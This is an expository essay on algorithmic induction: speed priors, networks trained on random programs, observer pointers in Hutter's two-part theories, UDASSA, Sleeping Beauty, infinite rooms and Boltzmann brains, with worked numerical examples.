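Speed matters more as the record grows, and eventually only the fastest programs carry significant weight. If one program takes n<sup>2</sup> steps to print n symbols and another takes n, then after a million symbols the slower program's weight has fallen by a factor of a million relative to the faster one's.

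The variant predicts almost as well as the universal prior when the source is easy to compute. If a 100-bit program prints the first n symbols of a sequence in n<sup>2</sup> steps, the variant gives those symbols a probability of at least 2<sup>−100</sup>/n<sup>2</sup>, so its total log loss is at most 100 + 2 log<sub>2</sub> n bits. This bound is about 140 bits after a million symbols, compared with 100 for the universal prior. Filan and colleagues proved a similar bound for probability distributions that a program can estimate in polynomial time. For Schmidhuber's original prior, they proved it only for deterministic sequences, and they suspect that it fails for random ones.

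Both speed priors can be computed to any desired accuracy, but slowly. The methods that Filan and colleagues give take exponential time for Schmidhuber's prior and doubly exponential time for the variant. Neither prior is computable in polynomial time, by Putnam's argument again. If one were, a program could use it to produce, in polynomial time, a sequence that contradicts every prediction the prior makes. The prior would then be wrong about every symbol, which is impossible because it makes few errors on any sequence computable in polynomial time.

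### What the speed prior implies about physics

Schmidhuber also proposed the speed prior as a hypothesis about where our universe comes from. If a Great Programmer with limited resources computes every possible world, he argued, the sensible choice is the algorithm FAST, which produces each world as quickly as the fastest program for that world, up to a constant factor. For a 300-bit program, that factor is about 2<sup>301</sup>. In a lecture published as Serious Science's *Speed Prior*, he defends the penalty for slowness by observing that computers generate most files within microseconds and very few over days. This is evidence about the files people want, and it is hard to see how it applies to universes.

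Several predictions follow if a deterministic program computes our universe and the speed prior describes how likely each program is. One, from Schmidhuber, is that the universe has at most a 2<sup>−n</sup> chance of lasting 2<sup>n</sup> times its present age. The universe is 13.8 billion years old, so taking n = 10, it has at most one chance in 1,024 of reaching about 14 trillion years. The bound assumes that later moments take about as long to compute as earlier ones.

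He also predicts that all apparent randomness is pseudorandom. A short, fast program would determine when each neutron decays and how each quantum measurement turns out, and events far apart might share hidden regularities. He urges physicists to look for such regularities in records of beta decay and in experiments on entangled particles.

This prediction depends on penalising program length twice, as Schmidhuber's prior does. Suppose that "copy n coin tosses to the output" takes 20 bits plus the n tosses, and that a pseudorandom generator takes 60 bits and runs equally fast. Under Schmidhuber's prior, the generator has 2<sup>920</sup> times the combined weight of all possible histories of 1,000 genuine tosses. Under Filan and colleagues' variant, which penalises length once, the genuine tosses have about a trillion times the generator's weight, however many tosses there are. A reasoner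 can therefore penalise slow programs without concluding that seemingly random events are pseudorandom.

A failed search could not refute the prediction either. Schmidhuber acknowledges that nobody can set a deadline for finding the generator, that gaps in the data could conceal it, and that the world's program might prevent its inhabitants from discovering it.

His prediction about quantum computers is easier to test. A complete description of 300 entangled two-state particles takes about 2<sup>300</sup> numbers, so the speed prior penalizes a program that simulates them directly by roughly 300 bits for its running time. In 2003 he concluded that large-scale quantum computation would not work well. In the Serious Science lecture he accepted that machines for simulating quantum systems might work, but not the universal ones that could break codes. A large universal quantum computer would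 be strong evidence against the speed prior as an account of our world.

Schervish's remark applies here too. A reasoner's shortage of time is no evidence that whatever produced the universe was also short of time. He can use a speed prior to save computation when predicting, but then the low probabilities it gives to slow worlds reflect his own limits and are not evidence about how long the universe will last.

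### Networks trained on random programs

A reasoner can do most of the computation in advance by training a neural network, which can then make each prediction quickly without searching through programs. In 2024 Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues generated data by running random programs on universal machines, with limits on program length and running time, and trained neural networks to predict the outputs, reducing their average log loss. When data come from a weighted mixture of sources, the mixture itself is the predictor with the lowest possible average log loss, so a perfectly trained network would reproduce the universal prior within the chosen limits.

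This reasoning doesn't extend to every network that predicts well. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that low loss doesn't show that a network weights programs by 2<sup>−length</sup>, since a predictor can exploit statistical regularities without approaching Kolmogorov complexity. This argument is strongest for networks trained on human text. When random programs generate the training data, those weights are built into the data, but it is uncertain how closely the network matches them.

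Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculated how much error can result when a network matches the ideal mixture imperfectly. They measure error by squaring the difference between the predicted and true probabilities of each symbol and summing the results. Let η be the number of bits by which the network's average total log loss exceeds the mixture's. Averaged over worlds by weight, the network's total error exceeds the mixture's by at most about 0.7η. In a particular world of weight w, the network's total error can reach the order of log<sub>2</sub>(1/w) + η/w.

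The two results differ greatly for rare worlds. If η is 0.01 bits, the average excess is at most 0.007. For a world of weight 2<sup>−20</sup>, the ideal predictor's total error is below 14, but the bound for the network is about 11,500.

Li and Teng show by construction that errors of this size can occur. They start with a sequence whose beginning has probability 2<sup>−20</sup> under the mixture, then change the network's next 10,485 predictions after that beginning to fifty-fifty and keep the rest. In the world that produces this sequence, the network makes all of those fifty-fifty predictions in a row. But each change adds at most one bit of loss, and only in the one case in a million where the beginning appears, so the average loss rises by less than 0.01 bits.

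Training on more data from a neglected family of worlds reduces the risk. If a tenth of the training data comes from that family, the extra error averaged over the family is on the order of log<sub>2</sub>(10) + 10η, however rare the family was originally. But the trainer has to know which family to include.

The choice of reference machine matters more for a network than for the exact prior. Li and Teng consider two machines that assign complexities differing by at most c bits. They prove that a network trained with one machine's weights and tested with the other's can have an average excess error on the order of c + 4<sup>c</sup>η. With c = 10 and η = 0.01, the second term is about 10,000.

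A good average also guarantees little about predictions in one particular world. If that world has a weight of 2<sup>−300</sup>, η/w is about 10<sup>88</sup>, so the network could be wrong about every symbol anyone will ever observe and still satisfy the bound.

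## Locating an observer inside a world

A world program prints an entire history, but a reasoner sees only a stream of observations from inside it. To get predictions from the program, he has to add a pointer to that stream, and the pointer's bits lower the hypothesis's weight just as the program's bits do.

### The program that runs every program

Schmidhuber's short program for all computable universes can work through a numbered list of all programs in rounds, a technique called dovetailing. In round one it runs program 1 for one step, in round two programs 1 and 2 for one step each, in round three programs 1 to 3, and so on. After 1,000 rounds, program 7 has run for 994 steps. Every program eventually gets as many steps as it needs, even though many of the others never finish.

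The programs' outputs are mixed together in one long string, but a simple rule can separate them. Hutter (2010), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, numbers every pair of a program and a position in its output, and uses these numbers as positions in the combined string. If a program never writes some part of its output, the corresponding positions in the combined string keep a symbol meaning "undefined".

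If our world is computable, that string contains its whole history, but it also contains every other computable continuation of our past. We therefore can't predict anything until we know which history is ours. Hutter points out that finding this out is as hard as finding an ordinary physical theory of our universe.

### Hutter's candidate theories

Hutter lists theories roughly in order of how large a world they describe. The geocentric model puts the Earth at the centre, and the heliocentric model makes it one of eight planets. Modern cosmology has billions of galaxies, and multiverse theories add universes with different properties. The universal theory, which is the dovetailing program, comes next. The last two theories are at the far end of the list. One is an infinite row of coin tosses, which contains every finite pattern somewhere. The other, which Hutter calls the "All-a-Carte" theory,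 produces every finite pattern without chance by writing out the binary numbers in order (1, 10, 11, 100 and so on).

The early moves to larger worlds gave astronomers better predictions and lost only an explanation of why we live on this planet and not another. Further along the list, the losses begin to matter. The physicist Lee Smolin suggested that black holes produce new universes with different properties. This would explain why a universe like ours exists, but it predicts little about ours until someone specifies which one we are in. String theory similarly needs a choice of how its extra dimensions are curled up.

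The All-a-Carte theory predicts nothing. Suppose a reasoner's record so far is 10110010. This is 178 in binary, so the record is the 178th entry in the list. To point to that entry, he has to write 178 in binary, which is 10110010 again, so the pointer is as long as the data. If the next bit is 0, the record becomes 101100100, and if it is 1, the record becomes 101100101. Both entries take nine bits to specify, so the theory gives neither more weight.

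Hutter concludes that a theory of everything is complete only when it includes the observer. A complete theory is a pair of programs. One of them, q, generates the world, and the other, s, extracts a stream of observations from it. The program s contains the observer's location, the direction he faces and what he is able to perceive. (To avoid disputes about human minds, Hutter uses a video camera as his observer.) Among all the pairs that reproduce the record so far, he selects the one with the smallest total length,

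ℓ(q) + ℓ(s).

The total keeps a theory from looking simple merely because it leaves the hard part to the observer. For the same reason, Hutter adds the length of a table that corrects the theory's errors. If the theory's laws involve chance, he also adds −log<sub>2</sub> of the probability they give to the record.

Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that the geocentric model takes 2,000 bits, plus 50 for s to read off what someone on Earth sees. The heliocentric model takes 1,200 bits, plus 150 because s has to convert positions around the Sun into positions in the Earth's sky. The totals are 2,050 and 1,350, so the heliocentric model is better even though its s is longer. If the geocentric model also needs a longer table of corrections, the difference grows.

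Hutter also estimates these lengths for our universe. He guesses that a program for the standard model of particle physics plus gravity would fill about ten pages, or 20,000 bytes, and that the shortest version might be a tenth of that, or 16,000 bits. To locate a person, he sorts all the stars that have ever existed by age. There are roughly 3 × 10<sup>22</sup>, so specifying the Sun takes 75 bits. Specifying the Earth takes three more, and specifying one person among seven billion takes another 33. The pointer is therefore 111 bits long, less than one per cent of the length of the laws.

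This count is too low because it omits the code a program would need to identify a star, a planet and a person in the raw output of the physics. Coordinates make that code unnecessary. Specifying a place in the observable universe to the nearest metre takes about 270 bits, and specifying a time since the big bang to the nearest second takes about 60. The total of about 330 bits is small compared with 16,000, and a universe a million times larger would add only 20 bits, which supports Hutter's view that large universes are acceptable.

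### When the pointer changes the ranking

In a comment that Wyeth quotes, Dai divides the description length of a hypothesis into the lengths of the laws, the initial conditions given the laws, and the pointer given both. The pointer's length depends on the world because a pointer can use landmarks. For example, "the first star to form" is a short description however many stars there are.

These figures are illustrative. The laws and initial conditions of our world together take 400 bits, and the pointer to the observer takes 300. The observer's record is 10,000 bits long and looks random to anyone who doesn't know the laws.

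| Hypothesis | Generating program | Picking out the world | Finding the observer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Our world alone | 400 | 0 | 300 | 700 |
| All computable worlds | 40 | 400 | 300 | 740 |
| All finite strings | 20 | 10,000 | 0 | 10,020 |
| A larger world with simpler laws | 300 | 0 | 450 | 750 |

If a world counted fully just for containing the observer, the program for all worlds would outweigh the program for our world alone by a factor of 2<sup>360</sup>, or about 10<sup>108</sup>. With the pointers included, it has about a trillionth of the weight of our world's program. Picking out our world takes about 400 bits because about 2<sup>400</sup> programs are no longer than its own.

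A better-designed pointer can't save many bits. It might, for example, describe an unusual feature of our world and search for the first world that has it. But the 40-bit program and this pointer would together form a program for our world. If the shortest such program is 400 bits long, the pointer must be at least 360 bits long, so the total can't be less than 700. The same reasoning applies to any theory that physicists discover. Adding "and all the other computable worlds exist too" lengthens the theory by at most a constant, so Hutter calls the universal theory nearly as good as the best ordinary one.

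The larger world in the last row has simpler laws but gets less weight than ours, by a factor of 2<sup>50</sup>, or about 10<sup>15</sup>. Its laws take 100 fewer bits to describe, but it has 2<sup>150</sup> times as many places to look, so locating the observer takes 150 more bits. A world of the same size would outweigh ours if the observer stood near a landmark that took few bits to describe. Which landmarks have short descriptions depends on the reference machine, so a different machine could reverse a difference of 50 bits.

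Hutter's rule selects a single pair of programs, whereas the universal prior adds up the weights of all of them, including pairs whose pointers locate copies of the observer elsewhere in a world. The two methods can disagree. Suppose one pair has 700 bits and predicts a 0, while three others have 701 bits and predict a 1. Hutter's rule predicts a 0, but the three longer pairs together have one and a half times the weight of the shortest, so the prior assigns a probability of 60 per cent to a 1. Hutter recognises the problem and recommends keeping all the pairs, weighted by length, when it matters.

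### Being at a random place in everything

Hutter also uses the dovetailing program, which runs all computable worlds, to justify the weights. If all these worlds exist and we are in a random one, with every program up to some enormous length equally likely, then by the padding argument we are most likely to be in the simplest world that fits our record. The dovetailing program makes no predictions by itself, but adding a random location recovers the universal prior.

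Hutter calls this the universal self-sampling assumption. The equal chances are an extra premise, because the combined string doesn't determine how to draw a location from it. His proof covers only observers who see their whole universe and so don't need a pointer. For other observers, he assumes that the program s is drawn at random as well.

The better-known self-sampling assumption in anthropic reasoning treats you as a random member of a reference class of observers. Hutter draws from all locations, "living or dead", and needs no such class. The observer's record then narrows down these locations, since few of them produce a record like a human's.

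### A reasoner who is part of the world

Most places from which a program could extract a stream of bits have nobody in them. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) gives the inside of a star and a random dust cloud as examples. The universal prior gives no extra weight to streams that arrive at a brain or a robot, so being a thinking thing is surprising under the prior, and specifying it takes some extra bits. Wyeth describes this as the prior not expecting to be "running on a computer". He finds this unreasonable because anything that makes inferences about our universe is part of that universe.

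The surprise cancels out of the odds when it adds the same number of bits in every world. It can matter a great deal when thinking things are easier to specify in one world than in another. Suppose that world A is almost entirely dead matter and that life has spread throughout world B. Both contain 2<sup>60</sup> thinking things (again an illustrative number), so specifying one of them takes 60 bits once the program can recognise them.

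| | World program | Recognising a thinking thing | Choosing one of them | Total | Total without recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A, mostly dead | 400 | 150 | 60 | 610 | 460 |
| World B, full of life | 450 | 20 | 60 | 530 | 510 |

The prior favours world B by 80 bits. A reasoner who assumes that he is a thinking thing leaves out the bits needed to recognise one, and so favours world A by 50 bits.

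A good reason to leave out the recognition cost is that a dust cloud cannot use a prior, so nobody who asks the question could have turned out to be one. But leaving it out requires defining a thinking thing, which brings back the choice of a reference class that Hutter's rule avoids. The bound on losses limits how much a recognition cost of 150 bits can harm predictions. But if worlds A and B produce the same stream, no observation will ever correct the odds between them. Wyeth thinks the mismatch lends some support to the argument that agents inside the hypotheses could influence the predictions, though he doubts that the argument succeeds.

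According to LessWrong Wiki's *The Problem with AIXI*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks AIXI is unsuitable as a design for real agents because it relies on Solomonoff's method. The method assumes that only observations and actions can pass between the reasoner and the world, a boundary called the "Cartesian barrier" after Descartes's separation of mind and body. A real predictor is a physical part of the world it studies. If heat flips a bit in its memory, its calculation goes wrong, but the theory assumes a calculation without errors.

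The barrier also hides an ambiguity about which stream the pointer should find. A reader of Wyeth's post observes that the data exist both where they originate and where they enter the predictor, which for a robot might be the camera and the computer. A pointer to either place fits the record equally well until someone unplugs the cable between them. The camera then keeps producing pictures while the computer receives nothing, so the two pointers make different predictions.

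An exact calculator of the universal prior couldn't exist in any of the computable worlds the prior weights, because a world containing one would be uncomputable. Someone in such a world could build a device based on Putnam's construction, such as a lamp that always does the opposite of what the calculator shows to be more likely. Wyeth notes that a robot in our universe would have to approximate the prior.

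*Law without law* (2017) starts instead with the state of an observer and doesn't assume that a world or physical laws exist. Its one postulate is that Solomonoff's method correctly predicts what the observer will see next. With no world to search, it needs no extra bits for a pointer to the observer, and it assumes the observer's existence rather than having to explain it. Hutter's two parts may still reappear, because the shortest program for a long record of a person's observations might well simulate a universe and then find the person in it.

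### Simplicity and theories of consciousness

Hutter's program s both finds the observer and turns the physics at that location into observations. The post *Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?* (30 November 2025; "SI" is Solomonoff induction) separates these jobs. It reconstructs an argument by the blogger cube_flipper in which a hypothesis has three parts: a physical model of the world, a pointer to a region of space and time, and a "phenomenal bridge" that takes any region and returns what it is like to be that region.

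The argument compares two kinds of bridge. Physicalists, as the post defines them, identify experience with some fairly simple physical phenomenon in the brain, such as a pattern in its electromagnetic field. Computationalists think that experience depends only on the computations a brain performs, so a perfect digital simulation of the brain would have the same experiences. The physicalist's bridge only has to pick out the field, while the computationalist's also has to interpret electrical components as logic gates, logic gates as machine code, and machine code as higher-level programs. If the bridges take, say, 100 and 250 bits and fit the observations equally well, the prior favours physicalism by a factor of 2<sup>150</sup>, or about 10<sup>45</sup>.

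The post's author finds this conclusion hard to accept and suspects that there is a simple definition of when a physical system implements a computation. Such a definition would shorten the computationalist's bridge, but nobody has found one, and if the right definition is uncomputable, no program can express it. Even a simple definition might not be enough, because the bridge starts from physics and the computationalist's version has to specify more.

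An experiment would probably not settle the matter. If surgeons could change the electromagnetic field in someone's brain without changing the brain's computations, the patient would report no difference, since the same computations would produce the same words. Physicalists could still say that the experience had changed and the patient was mistaken about it.

One of several objections from readers of *Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?* concerns a person who keeps moving to new kinds of hardware while the same computation continues. The physicalist's bridge would need an addition for each material, while the computationalist's would need only an account of implementation. The author sympathises but points out that a physicalist would expect the experience to change with each move, so the objection assumes its conclusion.

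Another reader argued that the computationalist's bridge can't be the more complex one, because a computational state contains less information than the physical state it belongs to. This doesn't follow, because program length measures the instructions, not the size of the output. A program that tests whether a number is prime outputs a single bit, yet it is longer than a program that copies the number. The same reader objected that the bridge is part of our description of the world, not part of the world. That may be a good reason to reject the whole approach, but within it, every instruction needed to get from the physics to the observations adds to the program's length.

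A bigger weakness is that the lengths of the bridges depend on how experience is encoded in bits. A physicalist might include details of the field that a computationalist would leave out. Hutter suggests using the signals in the optic and other sensory nerves as a person's data. A program can read those signals without any theory of consciousness, just as it can read a camera's.

The argument therefore also depends on the premise that a theory of consciousness is the same as a theory of bridges. The author describes this partly as an assumption against solipsism, because it takes a bridge that each person has tested only on himself and applies it to other people. The universal prior doesn't provide that premise, because a program that prints one person's observations gains no weight from being right about anyone else.

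## Weighing copies of an observer and infinite worlds

The same experience can occur at many places in one world, because someone has copied the observer or because the world is so large that it repeats itself. The universal prior adds up the weights of the programs that find each of these places. A copy's weight therefore depends on how many bits it takes to specify its location.

### From programs to observer-moments

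UDASSA stands for the universal distribution plus the absolute self-selection assumption. Dai proposed it on the everything list, and Finney (2005) summarised it in *UD + ASSA*. UDASSA applies the universal prior to observer-moments instead of streams of observations. An observer-moment is a stretch of experience so short that the observer notices no change within it. A detailed scan of the observer's brain during it would give a long string of bits. The moment's weight is the probability of that string under the prior for finished objects, which sums 2<sup>−length</sup> over all programs that print the string and halt.

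Under the absolute self-selection assumption, your chance of finding yourself in an observer-moment is proportional to its weight. Finney suspects most of the weight of moments like ours comes from programs that generate a universe and then pick out an observer, as in Hutter's two-part theories.

Taken literally, the assumption covers every string. The number 3 has a very short program, so it has far more weight than any person. Finney answers that we should compare ourselves only with objects of similar nature and complexity. The wiki page *UDASSA* suggests leaving the number 3 in, since our preferences don't depend on what happens to a number.

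The AI researcher Paul Christiano reached the same idea in 2011, apparently independently, and then credited Dai. He observed that people usually choose a universe by simplicity and an observer within it by a separate rule, and he proposed applying simplicity directly to experiences instead.

The separate rules usually involve counting. According to *Anthropic reasoning in infinite worlds*, the two most prominent are the strong self-sampling assumption and the self-indication assumption. Under the first, proposed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, you reason as if you were a random observer-moment from your reference class. Under the second, you favour worlds in proportion to how many observers they contain in your exact situation.

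Suppose two worlds, Small and Large, have equally long programs. Small has one inhabitant and Large has 1,024. The table gives the odds between them both if everyone in Large shares your exact experience and if only one person there does.

| Rule | All 1,024 share your experience | Only one does |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling among all inhabitants | Even | 1,024 to 1 for Small |
| Self-indication | 1,024 to 1 for Large | Even |
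| UDASSA, ten more pointer bits in Large | Even | 1,024 to 1 for Small |
| UDASSA, equally long pointers in both worlds | 1,024 to 1 for Large | Even |

UDASSA can thus agree with either rule. A pointer that identifies an inhabitant by number needs ten more bits in Large than in Small. A pointer that gives a position in space has the same length in both worlds if they take up the same amount of space.

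To use the self-sampling rule, we also have to decide who belongs in the reference class. If Large contains a million dogs and we include them, the odds in the last column rise from about a thousand to one to about a million to one. UDASSA replaces that decision with a question about pointer lengths, which is more definite in principle but not obviously easier to answer.

### What copying adds

Suppose that a program of k bits generates a world and finds an observer-moment in it, which therefore has a weight of 2<sup>−k</sup>. Someone then replaces the observer with N exact copies in the same laboratory. The old pointer now leads to the group, and choosing one member takes another log<sub>2</sub> N bits. The total weight is

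N × 2<sup>−(k + log₂ N)</sup> = 2<sup>−k</sup>.

With k = 700 and N = 1,024, each copy needs a program of 710 bits. All 1,024 programs together have a weight of 2<sup>−700</sup>, so copying the observer adds no weight.

Finney concluded the opposite, that an object has more weight the more copies of it exist. He is right if the pointer doesn't have to tell the copies apart. Suppose 300 bits of coordinates can specify any place in a world. A thousand copies in different places then have a thousand times the weight of one, because each copy's coordinates are 300 bits long and so each copy adds the same weight.

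Both kinds of pointer exist, so the prior adds their weights. If finding the laboratory by description takes 200 bits and finding it by coordinates takes 300, a single observer gets 2<sup>−200</sup> + 2<sup>−300</sup> of the world program's weight. A million copies together get 2<sup>−200</sup> + 2<sup>−280</sup>, which is almost the same. The number of copies begins to matter at around 2<sup>100</sup>.

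A copy adds the most weight if it sits at a place that is easy to describe. Suppose the original still takes 700 bits to describe, and someone puts a copy next to a landmark, where it takes only 690. That copy has 1,024 times the original's weight. A million copies at places that take 720 bits each would together have about the same weight as the original.

More copies of an observer-moment in a world can increase the weight it gets from that world, but never beyond the weight of the world program itself. This is because the pointers within a world form a prefix-free code, so their weights sum to at most one.

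### Sleeping Beauty

Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. What probability should she give to heads when she wakes?

Some people answer 1/2, because the coin is fair and she knew all along that she would wake. Others answer 1/3, because in 1,000 runs of the procedure, about 500 wakings would follow heads and about 1,000 would follow tails.

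UDASSA gives either answer, depending on the pointer. Suppose one bit specifies the result of the toss and, after tails, another bit specifies the waking. The codes are 0 for heads, 10 for tails on Monday and 11 for tails on Tuesday. Their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so heads has probability 1/2.

Now suppose that the pointer always names a day. Each combination of a result and a day takes two bits and weighs 1/4. Beauty is asleep on Tuesday if the coin lands heads, so the code for that combination doesn't output a waking. The other three codes are equally likely and only one has heads, so heads has a probability of 1/3.

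Other pointers give heads a different probability. If "the first waking" takes the same number of bits to specify after heads as after tails, and "the second waking" takes one more bit, the three wakings have weights in the ratio 2 : 2 : 1 and heads has a probability of 2/5. The prior adds up the weights of all such programs. If each program that names a day is three bits shorter than the shortest program that chooses the result first, these two kinds together give heads a probability of 9/26, or about 35 per cent.

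*UDASSA* raises a complication. Beauty can't tell her wakings apart, and if they are exactly alike, they are a single string with a single weight, which by itself gives no probability of heads. But we can sort the programs that print the string by whether the coin lands heads or tails in the worlds they generate, and compare the total weights of the two groups. Alternatively, we can suppose that each waking leaves a different trace in a part of her brain that she can't consult.

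The dispute depends on a difference of one bit, but translators between reasonable languages can be hundreds of bits long. So Beauty can't get an answer from UDASSA until she chooses a reference machine, and two sensible choices could give different answers.

### An endless row of rooms

Infinite worlds cause more trouble for counting rules. Suppose one world has a million numbered rooms with an identical person in each, and another has an endless row of such rooms. Under the self-indication rule, the person should be certain that he lives in the endless world. He must then divide that certainty equally among infinitely many rooms, which is impossible.

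*Algorithmic idealism* (Müller, 2024) describes a harder case, in which each copy differs very slightly from the one before. Copies far enough along the row have little in common with the original, so a counting rule needs a cutoff for what still counts as a copy. UDASSA needs no cutoff, because each distinct state is a separate string with its own weight.

Pointers keep the total finite. One prefix-free code for a room number is the number in binary, preceded by one fewer 0 than the number has binary digits. Room 1 becomes 1, rooms 2 and 3 become 010 and 011, and room 4 becomes 00100.

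| Rooms | Bits each | Weight each | Weight of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2–3 | 3 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 4–7 | 5 | 1/32 | 1/8 |
| 8–15 | 7 | 1/128 | 1/16 |

The groups' weights sum to one. The first 1,023 rooms hold 99.9 per cent of the weight, and the infinitely many observers in later rooms add only 0.1 per cent, so a reasoner who compares a world with 1,023 rooms and an endless one will find them almost equally likely.

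The drawback is that the people in the rooms don't count equally. The code for room 1,000 takes 19 bits, so the person in room 1 has 262,144 times as much weight as the person in room 1,000, although their experiences are identical.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds this hard to believe and offers a bet to show why. You wake once in room 1 and once in room 2, with no memory of the other waking, and your reference machine gives room 1 three times the weight of room 2. Each time, you are offered a bet that pays you $30 if you are in room 1 and costs you $70 if you are in room 2. The expected gain is 0.75 × $30 − 0.25 × $70 = $5, so you accept. But you accept in both rooms, so you always lose $40 in total.

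Someone who cares about both wakings can avoid the loss by adding up the winnings from both before deciding. That doesn't explain why the person at either waking should expect to be in room 1. Carlsmith sees no difference between the two people that could make you three times as likely to be one as the other.

Some inequality is unavoidable in an infinite world, since infinitely many people can't have equal positive probabilities. A code could assign the same length, about 21 bits, to each of the first million rooms and use unequal lengths only after that. But under such a code, a world with a million occupied rooms would outweigh a world with one occupied room by a million to one. Carlsmith points out that people dislike the self-indication rule for this same reason, because it lets a philosopher become nearly sure that the universe is crowded without observing it.

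### Boltzmann brains

A universe that lasts long enough will produce almost anything by chance. Drifting matter will occasionally form a brain that has false memories of a life on Earth and soon falls apart. Physicists call these Boltzmann brains. Müller considers a cosmological model in which they outnumber ordinary brains by 10<sup>100</sup> to one.

If you count observers in such a universe, you should be almost certain that you are a Boltzmann brain. The physicist Sean Carroll argues that this conclusion undermines itself, because if your memories arose by chance, you have no reason to trust the physics that led you to it.

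UDASSA gives a different answer, which we can derive from the lengths of the pointers. Suppose that a random patch of matter matches your brain state with probability 2<sup>−B</sup>. A universe with V patches then contains about V × 2<sup>−B</sup> matches. With evenly spread coordinates, a pointer to one of them takes log<sub>2</sub> V bits and so has a weight of 1/V. The total is

V × 2<sup>−B</sup> × 1/V = 2<sup>−B</sup>.

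The total weight of Boltzmann brains doesn't depend on the size of the universe, because a universe a billion times larger has a billion times as many of them, each with a billionth of the weight. Coordinates that give some places more weight than others don't change this on average, because the weights still sum to at most one and each patch is equally likely to match your state. Searching the universe for your exact state doesn't help either, because the program would have to contain that state.

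An ordinary observer lives on a planet within a few billion years of the big bang. Coordinates for a metre of space and a second of time in the observable universe took about 330 bits, so we can allow 1,000 bits in total to include some code for reading a brain. If B is 10,000, the ordinary observer outweighs all the Boltzmann brains together by a factor of 2<sup>9000</sup>, so you should expect to go on living on Earth.

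The argument works only if ordinary observers are at places with short descriptions. If every pointer used evenly spread coordinates for the entire history of the universe, the ordinary observer's weight would also be 1/V, and the Boltzmann brains would have more total weight because there are more of them. So this answer relies on the same unequal weighting that seemed unfair to the person in room 1,000. If a reasoner flattens the weights enough to treat all places equally, Boltzmann brains again have most of the weight.

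### Objections to absolute weights

Dai himself later gave up UDASSA in favour of a theory about choosing policies. One of his objections is that UDASSA doesn't tell people what will happen to them next, which they care about. Suppose someone copies you at noon and copies the copy at one o'clock. At two o'clock there are three people who remember your morning. Should you expect to be the original with probability 1/2, because you had an even chance of being the original or the copy after the first copying, or 1/3, because there are three of you?

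UDASSA gives each of the three observer-moments a weight, but it has no rule that links any of them to you at noon. A strict supporter replies that there is no link to find, because nobody "becomes" one copy or another, and that you should choose the action that leads to the best collection of weighted moments.

A more conciliatory reply considers only the moments that contain a memory of noon. If the three pointers are equally long, the original gets 1/3 of the weight. If each copying adds one bit to the pointer of everyone it produces, the original gets 1/2 and the other two get 1/4 each. This is the Sleeping Beauty problem again. The reply also leaves "next" undefined, because moments at half past two and forty years later contain the same memory and also have weight.

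Christiano raises another objection with a computer two atoms thick that simulates a mind, and that someone could slice into two working computers, each one atom thick. If the two thin computers together have more weight than the thick one, the slicing must add weight at some point, and it is hard to say when. UDASSA avoids this problem. If a pointer to a layer takes 300 bits, each layer contributes 2<sup>−300</sup>, and the total is 2<sup>−299</sup> both before and after the slicing.

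So a mind on thick hardware counts twice as much as the same mind on thin hardware. Suppose you learn that you live on the thick computer, and its owner will either move you to a thin one or toss a coin and switch you off if it lands tails. Both options halve your expected weight, so UDASSA implies that you should be indifferent between them, and Dai asks whether you would accept that. Most people would much prefer the move, which they wouldn't notice.

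A reader of Christiano's essay replied that the pointer could be a program that finds the computer at an early date and then follows the computation wherever it goes, rather than a set of coordinates. Making the hardware thinner doesn't lengthen such a program, but slicing the computer in two adds one bit to choose which half to follow. On this view, the thickness of the hardware hardly matters, and the two halves share the original weight. The reply works if tracking programs are shorter than coordinates, which seems plausible for a computer but is hard to establish.

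Extracting an observer-moment can also take many bits. *UDASSA* discusses a thought experiment by Andy Drucker in which a computer simulates your brain on encrypted data, without decrypting it, while the only key is in another galaxy. A program that prints your observer-moment must find both the computer and the key. If each takes 300 bits to find, encryption has reduced your weight by a factor of 2<sup>300</sup>. Destroying the key afterwards would make little difference, since the program could look for it at an earlier time. But no key ever existed for a brick wall, so although some far-fetched interpretation of its atoms would yield your thoughts, the program would have to supply those thoughts itself.

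Carlsmith's main doubt is that nobody knows how the shortest programs locate us. He imagines that God tosses a coin and, on heads, creates ten identical people. Their rooms are numbered with the first ten primes from left to right, and their hats get larger from right to left. On tails, God creates ninety people in a similar arrangement. The self-indication rule gives heads a probability of 1/10, and the self-sampling rule gives 1/2. To apply UDASSA, we would have to know whether using primes, hats or something else gives the shortest pointer.

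He also questions whether a program divides neatly into a world and a pointer. The shortest program might use the same bits for both, for example by treating the code for the laws of physics as a set of coordinates. We then couldn't compare two observers in a world by comparing the lengths of their pointers. Christiano has said that he doesn't hold this assumption in its simple form either.

One partial reply appeals to dominance. According to GreaterWrong's *UDASSA*, UDASSA's odds can differ from those of another sampling rule only by a factor that depends on the other rule's complexity. If that factor is at most 2<sup>50</sup>, a person who uses UDASSA can't lose more than 50 bits by not using the other rule. Carlsmith answers that anyone can get similar protection by splitting their confidence among several rules.

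His doubts are justified for puzzles that depend on a few bits, such as his own coin toss. They are much weaker against the argument about Boltzmann brains, where the difference was 9,000 bits. An error of several hundred bits in the pointer, or a change of reference machine, would not reverse that argument's conclusion.

### Müller's observers without a world

*Law without law* starts from the expectations that Dai found missing. An observer's state is a finite string of bits that contains all his memories and present observations. If the state is now x, it will next be either x0 or x1, and Solomonoff's normalised prior gives the probability of each.

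These chances are meant to be objective, like the half-life of an atom. An insect walking over the edge of a table has a high chance of experiencing a fall next, even if it has no beliefs. Since the chances depend on the reference machine, Müller counts a statement as a prediction only if it holds on every universal machine.

He then asks why such an observer should see a lawful world, and first proves that regularities persist. If a program can check a property, such as "at least 90 per cent of the bits so far are 1s", and the property can always continue to hold, then a program can print an endless sequence that always has it. By dominance, the property therefore has a positive chance of never failing. This means that the chance of failure at the next step must approach zero as the property continues to hold, and that these chances have a finite sum.

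He next proves that, for any computable probability law μ, the observer's chances converge to those of μ with probability at least 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup>, where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ. The proof applies dominance to the set of sequences on which Solomonoff's predictions converge to μ. Since this set has probability one under μ, it has probability at least 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> under the prior.

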